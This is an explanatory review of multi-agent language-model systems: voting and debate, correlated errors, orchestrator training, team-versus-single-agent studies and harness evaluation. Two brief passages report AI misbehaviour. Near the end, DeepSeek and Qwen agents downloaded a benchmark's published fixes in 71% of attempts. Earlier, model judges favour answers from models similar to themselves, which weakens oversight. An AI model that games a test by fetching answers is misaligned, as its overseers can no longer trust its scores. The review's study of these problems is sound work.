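Debate uses many more tokens than voting because the agents read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a debate between K agents over T rounds, counting the first answers as a round:

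KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the fraction of the tokens in a question and its answer that belong to the answer. If questions and answers are equally long, r is 1/2, and a debate in which five agents answer once and revise once uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers. A fair test would therefore compare the debate with a vote over 20 independent answers.

### The mathematics of voting

Suppose five voters each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

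10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Voting can also reduce accuracy. If five voters choose independently between two answers and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. When there are many possible wrong answers and the voters' mistakes are scattered among them, the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

Voting over repeated runs of one model raises accuracy less than the 84% figure suggests, because the model finds some questions harder than others. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of answering each of seven questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of three others, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 69%. A vote over five runs raises this only to 71%, and with many more runs it settles at 70%, because the vote gets the seven easier questions right and the other three wrong. *Multi-agent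 Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that, with more runs, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

For numerical estimates, the usual way to combine answers is to average them. If each of n estimates has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, then

variance of the average = rσ² + (1 − r)σ² ÷ n

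More estimates shrink only the second term. With σ² = 1 and r = 0.4, five estimates give a variance of 0.52 and a hundred give 0.406, but no number of estimates can bring it below 0.4. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent estimates that would do equally well:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

This can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 in the example. The same formula gives a rough measure of how many independent votes a panel is worth. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three trading signals from language models had a correlation of 0.96, so together they were worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if the signals had been independent.

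*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in rough numerical estimates. Within one model, the random differences between runs were almost uncorrelated, so averaging removes them. But different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, and averaging more estimates can't remove an error that all the models share. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme values.

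### How alike the models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

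Some of this agreement on wrong answers may come from tempting options that would also attract people, but it still makes a vote less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote by 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right:

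similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the level of agreement that two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was deserved, because the similar models were often more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key,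 Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

A model used as a judge can approve many wrong answers if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and a judge, also 80% accurate, approves any answer that matches its own. If their mistakes were independent, the judge would approve about 13 of the 200 wrong answers. If the judge missed half of those 200 questions and chose the same wrong option on 60% of the ones it missed, it would approve 60. Choosing a judge from another company helps only somewhat. An operator should therefore use questions with known answers to measure how often a judge approves wrong answers from the model it will check.

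Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate test of which of two responses was better.

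*Hidden Clones* (2026) suggests giving each model family a single vote, so that a large family of near-copies can't outvote the other families. This helps only if the pool has more models from some families than from others, and it can't remove mistakes that the families share.

### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Combining different models seems a good way to avoid shared errors, but weaker models also add more mistakes of their own. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off by replacing the answers from six different models with six answers from the strongest one, which they call Self-MoA. The same aggregator merged the answers in both cases. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with reference answers, the strongest model scored 53.1% alone and the other five scored 25.4% to 43.9%. The mixture of all six scored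 59.1%, and Self-MoA scored 65.7%.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used three specialist models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. Self-MoA with the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures on each subject. That comparison favours Self-MoA, because someone has to know the subject in advance to pick the specialist. When the questions came from all three subjects and Self-MoA had to use one model throughout, two mixtures beat it by less than half a percentage point.

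Across about 70 combinations of models and settings, better and more diverse answers both improved the result, but quality mattered more than diversity. This helps explain why later studies disagree. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that, with the same number of agents, a mixture beat the best single model on formal logic. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found that a diverse ensemble beat Self-MoA when the models were equally good. But Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, found that enlarging a pool often made it perform worse than its best member, and that choosing models from one family worked best.

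A sensible default is to sample the best model several times and add another model only if it is about equally good and fails on different questions. Li and colleagues merged 30 answers from one model, then added a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2 points when the second model was equally good and fell by more than 1.5 points when it was 5% worse.

### Whether debate adds anything to voting

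*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of debate from the effect of having several answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests. The researchers took a vote on these answers, let the copies debate, and then took another vote. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which every copy could read all the others' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
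|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote before any debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The two-round debate did better than a single agent, but a vote on the first answers did better still and took less compute. Qwen's loss came from arithmetic, where its accuracy fell from 99% to 76% after two rounds of debate. Its average on the other six tests barely changed.

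Choi and colleagues explain the lack of benefit with a model in which agents only count answers. An agent's belief is like an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 70% of the time. It reads five answers from agents like itself and adds a ball for each. On average, 3.5 of the new balls are for the right answer, which makes 10.5 out of 15, still 70%. A particular debate may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but the expected change is zero, which makes the process a martingale.

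The weak point of this argument is its assumption that agents can't tell good reasoning from bad. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the argument alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that, under different assumptions, debate can beat a vote. Real agents seem to have some ability to recognise a better answer. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which tested 23 small models, debate changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities. Yet three agents debating for three rounds did no better than a vote over nine independent answers, and nearly all of the improvement from debate came in the first exchange.

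Other recent comparisons had mostly similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of those comparisons, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also sample several answers.

Communication helps more when agents hold different evidence. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested debate and two other group methods on six benchmarks where every agent saw the whole question, and none of the methods beat a vote with the same compute. Groups beat the vote when the answer was spread over more documents than any one agent could read. That gain came from dividing the reading among agents, which is a job for an orchestrator.

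### Having the right answer and picking it

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 88%. A vote would usually fail on such a problem if the wrong answers tended to agree. A perfect verifier would find a right answer whenever there was one, so the system would succeed 88% of the time.

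A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers is much less useful on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. When the model is right 10% of the time, 69% of the accepted answers are right. When the model is right 1% of the time, only 17% of them are. Generating more candidates doesn't change these percentages, because it adds right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. With a sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong answer, extra tries can only help. A formal proof checker comes close to being sound for mathematics.

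Voting and verification can even favour different groups of models. Suppose three models answer four yes-or-no questions, A to D, and each gets two wrong:

| | Model 1 fails on | Model 2 fails on | Model 3 fails on | Vote is right | Some model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared failure on A | A, B | A, C | A, D | 75% | 75% |
| No failure shared by all | A, B | A, C | B, C | 25% | 100% |

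In both groups, every model is right half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero. But the group with a shared failure is much better for voting, and the other group is much better for a system with a sound verifier.

Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. That rate limits the accuracy of any method that returns one of the models' own answers, including a vote, a router or a cascade. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in the study failed on the same 17, so no such method could have scored above 94.8%. An estimate based on pairwise correlations gave about seven shared failures. Merging can in principle exceed the limit, because the aggregator may write an answer that none of the models gave.

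In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the formal problem descriptions that a solver program works from. One attempt per problem improved 64 of 150 test cases. With five attempts, and a verifier that rejected invalid versions and kept the one that performed best on practice cases, the number rose to 101. Twenty attempts gave 106, but choosing the best of the twenty on the test cases themselves would have given 128, so selecting on practice cases sometimes missed a better version. An agent that tested and repaired its own work was not clearly better than five independent attempts with the same checks.

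### A million steps without an error

Voting is most effective when a program can apply it to each small step of a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

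MAKER makes a separate set of model calls for every move. Each call receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next step. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case, the chance of getting a step right is

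1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run. For that chance to be 95%, the error rate per vote can be no higher than this:

| Lead required (k) | Highest error rate per vote |
|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 20 million |
| 2 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 3 | 0.36%, or about 1 in 270 |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3.3% |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with k = 3. Its error rate on short responses was around 1 in 1,000, well below the limit. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake, using a little over three votes per step on average.

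The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the researchers also tried to remove responses likely to share a mistake. MAKER discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Responses beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding responses this way reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

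One step still took 18 votes. In the sample responses, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, so it mistook the bottom disk for the top one and proposed an illegal move. The right answer eventually won, but if the model had misread the list more often than it read it correctly, more votes would have made failure more likely.

The method depends on small steps. At a 1% error rate per move, only about one response in 23,000 would get 1,000 moves in a row right, so the system would almost never collect matching correct votes. Each step also needs an answer that a program can compare with other answers, and it has to be solvable from a short description of the current state. The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions, and the researchers supplied the strategy in advance. They acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether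 a model could carry out a known plan without error.

Most office and software work is harder to divide this way. Two good fixes for the same bug rarely match character for character, so counting identical answers may produce no winner, and a developer would need tests to choose between them. Dividing a task also requires finding the right steps. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose and vote on ways to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

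## Directing a team of models or agents

MAKER's designers knew in advance how to divide their puzzle into steps. In most jobs, someone has to work out how to divide the task first, and in a team of agents the orchestrator does this. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) recorded how agents handle financial questions, like how a merger will affect a company. A single agent ran one search at a time, starting with the news and then the company's official filings, and didn't cover enough ground. In a team, one sub-agent took news and regulation, a second the filings, and a third the effect on operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings.

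### From plan to finished answer

The orchestrator starts with a plan that lists the parts of the job and which of them depend on the results of others. It then assigns the parts. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats each assignment as four choices: the sub-agent's role, the model that runs it, the tools it may use and the text it starts with.

Sub-agents working on independent parts of a task run at the same time, each in its own context window. A sub-agent may read fifty web pages and send back a one-paragraph summary. These summaries keep the orchestrator's context short, which is a major reason for using a team, but the orchestrator can't use anything they leave out.

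The orchestrator should next check the results against the request and against each other, and request again any part that is missing or contradictory. If the filings mention a second merger, it may have to change the plan and start another round. Once the parts pass, it assembles the answer. Gao and colleagues had a language model grade ten orchestrators on dividing the task, assigning the parts and assembling the answer. Assembling got the lowest marks, and the weaker models did especially badly at it.

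### Fixed workflows and prompted orchestrators

In a fixed workflow, a programmer decides in advance how to divide every task among the agents. An insurer might send every claim to one agent that extracts the facts, another that compares them with the policy and a third that drafts a reply. Engineers can test each stage separately, and the cost per claim hardly varies. The workflow fails when a claim needs a step that nobody planned.

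A developer can instead give a general model a list of helpers and tell it to direct them. This is easy to set up but can make results much worse. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 35.1% on Humanity's Last Exam with a search engine and a code interpreter. When it could also call other models, its score fell to 21.2% because it passed most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-8B, a far weaker model, rose from 4.7% to 30.6% and outscored GPT-5 as an orchestrator because it relied heavily on a stronger helper, GPT-5 itself.

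Newer general models still differ a lot in how well they direct other models. Gao and colleagues had ten models direct the same pool of small worker models on eight kinds of task. The directing models could not use tools or answer by themselves. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 43.5 and Qwen3-30B 25.2, while the worker models averaged between 17.9 and 24.4 on their own. The benchmark ranks orchestrators, but it can't show whether a strong model should delegate at all, because it has no score for GPT-5.4 working alone with the same tools.

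Running more sub-agents at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most in parallel, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time.

### Training a model to direct others

A developer can also train the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, usually while keeping the worker models fixed. The reward then determines how the orchestrator learns to direct the workers.

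Su and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B to call search engines, code interpreters and other models. An attempt that fails the task earns nothing. A successful one earns

R = Σ pₖmₖ

where the m terms measure success, cost, speed and how often the orchestrator used each tool, scaled from 0 to 1 across a batch of attempts. The weights p express what the user wants. If some attempts in the batch fail, and the user gives success a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else a weight of 0, a successful attempt earns between 1 and 1.5, and cheaper successes earn more than expensive ones. Training also varied the prices and the available tools, so that the model couldn't simply memorise one favourite.

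The result, Orchestrator-8B, scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. The fairest comparison is with the same Qwen3-8B before training, which scored 30.6% with the same helpers. Training also cut the average cost over this test and a second one from 27.6 cents to 9.2 cents. Orchestrator-8B did slightly better than GPT-5 with search and code, at under a third of the cost. But its score depended heavily on the helpers, dropping to 22.0% with a pool that lacked GPT-5 and was not used in training. That was still higher than any other orchestrator scored with that pool.

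*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana AI's Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes its whole plan before any worker model starts. The plan consists of three lists: the subtasks in plain words, the worker for each, and the earlier answers that worker may see. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to develop an algorithm and another to implement it after reading the first model's answer. The reward is 0 for a plan that a program can't parse, 0.5 for a readable plan that leads to a wrong answer, and 1 for a right answer. The reward doesn't account for cost, but the plans averaged only three of the five permitted steps.

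Training the Conductor took just 960 problems. It averaged 77.3% across seven tests, against 74.8% for GPT-5, the best of its workers. When the researchers ran all the models under a common setting, its lead was larger, at 61.9% over three tests against 52.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Conductor also beat single models that revised their own answers up to five times. A 3-billion-parameter version learned to pick the same workers but scored lower on programming. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to less helpful instructions, so an orchestrator must write good instructions as well as choose the right models.

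Moonshot's Agent Swarm is built for much larger teams. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the version in Kimi K2.6 can direct up to 300 sub-agents through 4,000 steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* explains that training changes only the orchestrator. If the sub-agents learned at the same time, it would be hard to tell whether a better result came from better direction or better work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward as

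r = r(result) + λ₁ · r(parallel) + λ₂ · r(finish)

The second term discourages an orchestrator from giving everything to one sub-agent. On its own, that term would reward creating pointless sub-agents, so the third term rewards sub-agents that finish their parts. Both λ values shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

Moonshot measures progress in critical steps, which count only the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 40, and only splitting the longest part can shorten it. Moonshot reports that Kimi needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent in large searches, but it has not published enough about the data and training for anyone else to reproduce this. In the one outside result here, Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with this training, came only ninth of ten in *SwarmBench*.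 That test used a different harness and different workers, so it may not have measured what the training was meant to improve.

MAESTRO, from Wu and colleagues, chooses a model and a skill together. Its 4-billion-parameter orchestrator directs five specialist models, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on tasks with images. Each call specifies a model, a skill and a question, for example a chart-reading model, the chart skill and the figure to look up. The orchestrator gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a badly formed call.

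MAESTRO averaged 70.1% on ten tests, against 69.3% for GPT-5. Removing the skills lowered the average by 2.7 points and removing the specialist models lowered it by 12.1, so most of the benefit came from the models. Before training, the orchestrator with the same helpers scored 52.7%, slightly worse than the 54.7% for answering directly. Training without a reward for right answers lowered the score by 8.8 points, and training without the penalty for malformed calls lowered it by 13.1, so a good part of what the orchestrator learned was evidently how to write a valid request.

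### When the orchestrator always calls the same model

A trained orchestrator can end up sending nearly all its calls to one model in its pool. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) found that Router-R1, the router trained on live calls, sent 98% of its calls to Llama 3.1 70B, the most expensive model available to it. The paper calls this routing collapse. The cause is probably similar to that of gate collapse in a mixture of experts. Once the large model has earned more rewards, the orchestrator tries the others less often and never learns which steps they could handle for less money. An operator can detect the collapse by counting calls per model.

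SkillOrchestra's remedy is a handbook instead of further training. (A "skill" here is an ability that a step requires, such as symbolic logic, not a stored procedure.) To write the handbook, the system runs the same task with different models and compares a success with a failure. A language model then names the ability that made the difference. The handbook records each model's success rate and cost on steps that need each ability. The system splits an ability in two if a model's results on it vary widely, and merges two abilities if the models' records on them look the same.

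At each step, the orchestrator decides what kind of work to do next, such as searching or coding, and which abilities that work requires. It then weighs each model's expected success on that step against its cost, whereas a model router does this for a whole request.

With the handbook, 15% of calls went to Llama 3.1 70B. Average accuracy on seven question-answering tests was 47.4%, compared with 41.6% for Router-R1, and the cost fell from 51.8 to 38.4 cents. On questions that need several documents, the handbook scored 84.3% for $72.70, Su and colleagues' trained orchestrator scored 76.3% for $92.70, and a prompted Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.9% for $1,729.

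The same handbook improved five orchestrators by 15 to 24 points without retraining. A more detailed handbook isn't always better, because a weak orchestrator may misjudge which of two similar abilities a step needs. The system therefore tests versions of the handbook and keeps the one that suits the orchestrator.

*SkillOrchestra* describes collapse as common in orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning, but its detailed evidence comes from Router-R1. Su and colleagues' orchestrator spread its calls fairly evenly, probably because its reward took cost into account and the tools and prices kept changing during training.

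### When a team does better than one agent

Most claims in favor of agent teams rest on comparisons with a single agent that had a smaller budget. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget, tools and prompts. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

They tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and a program joins their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator, while the agents in a decentralised team discuss the task as equals. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and discussion between agents. The table gives average success rates.

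| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best of the four designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1%, centralised |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7%, decentralised |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4%, decentralised |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0%, independent |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1%, hybrid |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6%, hybrid |

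Unlike the Minecraft tasks, financial analysis splits well among agents, because one can study a company's costs without waiting for another to study its revenue. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. Only the third agent did any necessary work, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for planning.

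Averaged over all tasks and team designs, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%, so a developer who picks a team without looking at the task should expect no improvement.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold correctly predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 cases on the two coding benchmarks. It is only a rule of thumb, because they calculated it from two estimated effects, one of which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On office tasks, the decentralised team improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help either, since the centralised team did worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored 34%.

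In the study, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53.4%. Centralised teams failed on 53.7%. Central checking therefore does seem to help, but much less than suggested by the claim, often attributed to this study, that errors grow 17 times without it. The figures behind that claim are 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the record, and don't count wrong answers.

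The budget rule affects how to read these results, because a company with a valuable question can spend more. The average of 4,800 tokens per task left each member of a team of four with very few tokens, and Kim and colleagues expect the quality of each agent's reasoning to drop sharply beyond three or four agents.

Anthropic's research system, described in June 2025, used Claude Opus 4 to plan the search and several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to carry it out. On Anthropic's internal test, the team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, whereas a single agent used about four times as many. In a related analysis, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results on a web research test. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more, which a single agent with a limited context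 window would struggle to match however much was spent on it.

Kim and colleagues also found that, in web research, strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak sub-agents under a strong one, for all three companies' models. This fits the success of the small trained orchestrators, which direct much stronger models.

The best size for a team is unsettled. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while copies of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in discussions with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), from November, found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents. Total token use kept rising in larger teams, so a team of eight is not necessarily the cheapest or the best.

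### How much time a team saves

Suppose 80% of a job can be split among ten agents and the other 20% has to happen in order. If one agent needs 100 minutes, the team needs at least

20 + 80 ÷ 10 = 28 minutes

which is 3.6 times faster. A hundred agents would bring this to 4.8, and no number could bring it to more than 5. Kimi's best figure, 4.5 times faster with up to 300 sub-agents, is about what the formula gives when 78% of a job can be split. Uneven parts make things worse. If one of the ten agents takes 16 minutes instead of 8, the whole job takes 36 minutes and the gain falls to 2.8.

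Dividing a job among agents uses more tokens in total. Suppose the job takes 100,000 tokens of work, and each agent must first read 20,000 tokens of background. Counting each token once, a single agent uses 120,000. An orchestrator and ten sub-agents use 220,000 tokens to read the background eleven times, so with the work they use 320,000. If each sub-agent also sends the orchestrator a 1,000-token summary, the total is 330,000, or 2.75 times as much as the single agent uses.

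The orchestrator could give each sub-agent a 4,000-token extract instead of the full background, which would reduce the total to 170,000 tokens. But it may cut a sentence that a sub-agent needs.

### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of failed runs and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Human judges using the taxonomy agreed closely with one another. The kinds fall into three groups: a poorly specified task or team, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or faulty checks. Four failures are worth looking for in any team's record.

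| Failure | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Lost requirement | A condition in the user's request is missing from a sub-agent's instructions | Copy fixed conditions into every assignment word for word |
| Duplicated work | Two sub-agents run the same searches or edit the same file | State where each part ends and who owns each file |
| Premature stopping | The answer arrives while a part is missing or a sub-agent is still running | Have the harness check a list of required parts |
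| Unchecked handover | A sub-agent's figure reaches the final answer and nobody opened its source | Require evidence with each result, and test it before use |

Vague assignments can cause the first two together. In one case Anthropic described, the orchestrator asked for research on the shortage of computer chips. One sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 shortage, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Each had followed its instructions reasonably well. Anthropic responded by giving every sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits.

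Kim and colleagues built on MAST and measured how often particular errors occurred in each design. Agents working alone left out something already established in 16% to 25% of cases. An orchestrator cut this to 8.3%, but in independent teams it stayed at 24.1%. Teams can also have coordination failures that a single agent can't, such as misreading another agent's message or claiming the same task. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where agents communicated with both an orchestrator and each other, so adding more communication to fix a team can create new errors.

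The weakest stage also depends on the job. In *SwarmBench*, orchestrators had most trouble dividing mathematics problems, assigning work in the search for the cause of a computer fault, and assembling long reports. A developer who grades only the final answer won't know which of these to improve. (Finding the one agent that caused a failure is harder still.)

### One agent or several

It makes sense to start with one agent and give it the budget that the team would have had. A team is worth considering if that agent still fails often and the job either has parts that can proceed without each other's results or has more material than one context window can hold. A reasonable first team has three or four sub-agents and an orchestrator that checks each result, and it should be kept only if it beats the single agent by enough to justify the extra tokens. If every step depends on the one before,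 a single agent is the better choice.

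## Measuring which component the ability comes from

Suppose a company's agent solves 40% of its test tasks. The company changes both its model and its harness in the same month, and the agent then solves 80%. To measure how much each change contributed, the company also has to test the new model with the old harness and the old model with the new harness.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
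| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 60% | 80% |

If the company counts the model first, the model gets 20 points (40 to 60) and the harness gets the other 20 (60 to 80). If it counts the harness first, the harness gets 10 points and the model gets 30. Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average them:

model = (20 + 30) ÷ 2 = 25

harness = (20 + 10) ÷ 2 = 15

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The two parts' values always add up to the whole gain, but they don't show that 10 of the 40 points appear only when both new parts are present (80 − 60 − 50 + 40 = 10), because the average credits half of those points to each part.

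An ablation gives different figures. Removing the new model from the finished system lowers the score by 30 points and removing the new harness lowers it by 20, which adds up to more than the 40 points gained. When two parts do the same job, such as interchangeable experts inside a network, ablation can instead understate their contribution and make both look useless.

In real results, the gain credited to each component also depends on the order in which the components are changed. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiled scores from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. In mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 64.9%. In the more elaborate OpenHands, they solved 66.4% and 70.4%. Switching to OpenHands therefore adds 13.6 points if it happens before the model upgrade and 5.5 if it happens after.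 Averaged over both orders, OpenHands accounts for about 9.5 points of the total 17.6-point gain, slightly more than the newer model.

A system with five changeable parts has 32 combinations and 120 orders, so most researchers settle for removing one part at a time.

### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison gives both systems the same token budget, including tokens used by sub-agents and summaries, as in comparisons of agent teams. A buyer will also want results at each system's normal budget, because extra tokens improve the results of some harnesses but not others.

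The agents being compared must have the same tasks and the same access to the answers. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, threw out their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix from the internet in 71% of their attempts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, dropped a harness for an airline-service test after finding that the harness's built-in examples came from the test itself. A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can also distort a comparison. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

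Researchers also have to repeat runs with nothing changed. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses on 445 tasks, the scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In a second run, one harness scored 3.4 points below another, a difference that was statistically significant on a standard test. When the two runs were combined, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant. They calculate that a study with only 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points about half the time.

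Researchers should remove each component in turn while keeping the rest of the system fixed. Two commercial harnesses differ in their prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules, so comparing them can't show which one caused a difference in performance.

### Changing the harness or the model

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific results and 11 of 12 on fixing software. On web navigation, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in another. Two systems in the study had accuracy within two percentage points of each other, but one cost about nine times as much ($1,577 against $171). Those systems used different models as well as different harnesses, so the cost difference can't be attributed to the harness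 alone.

Liu and Han's study is the most careful of the newer ones. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning an unchanged system, while changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

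The harness did affect some models' scores. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. OpenCode ended 34 attempts this way, and 33 of them failed. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher on the hard tasks in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

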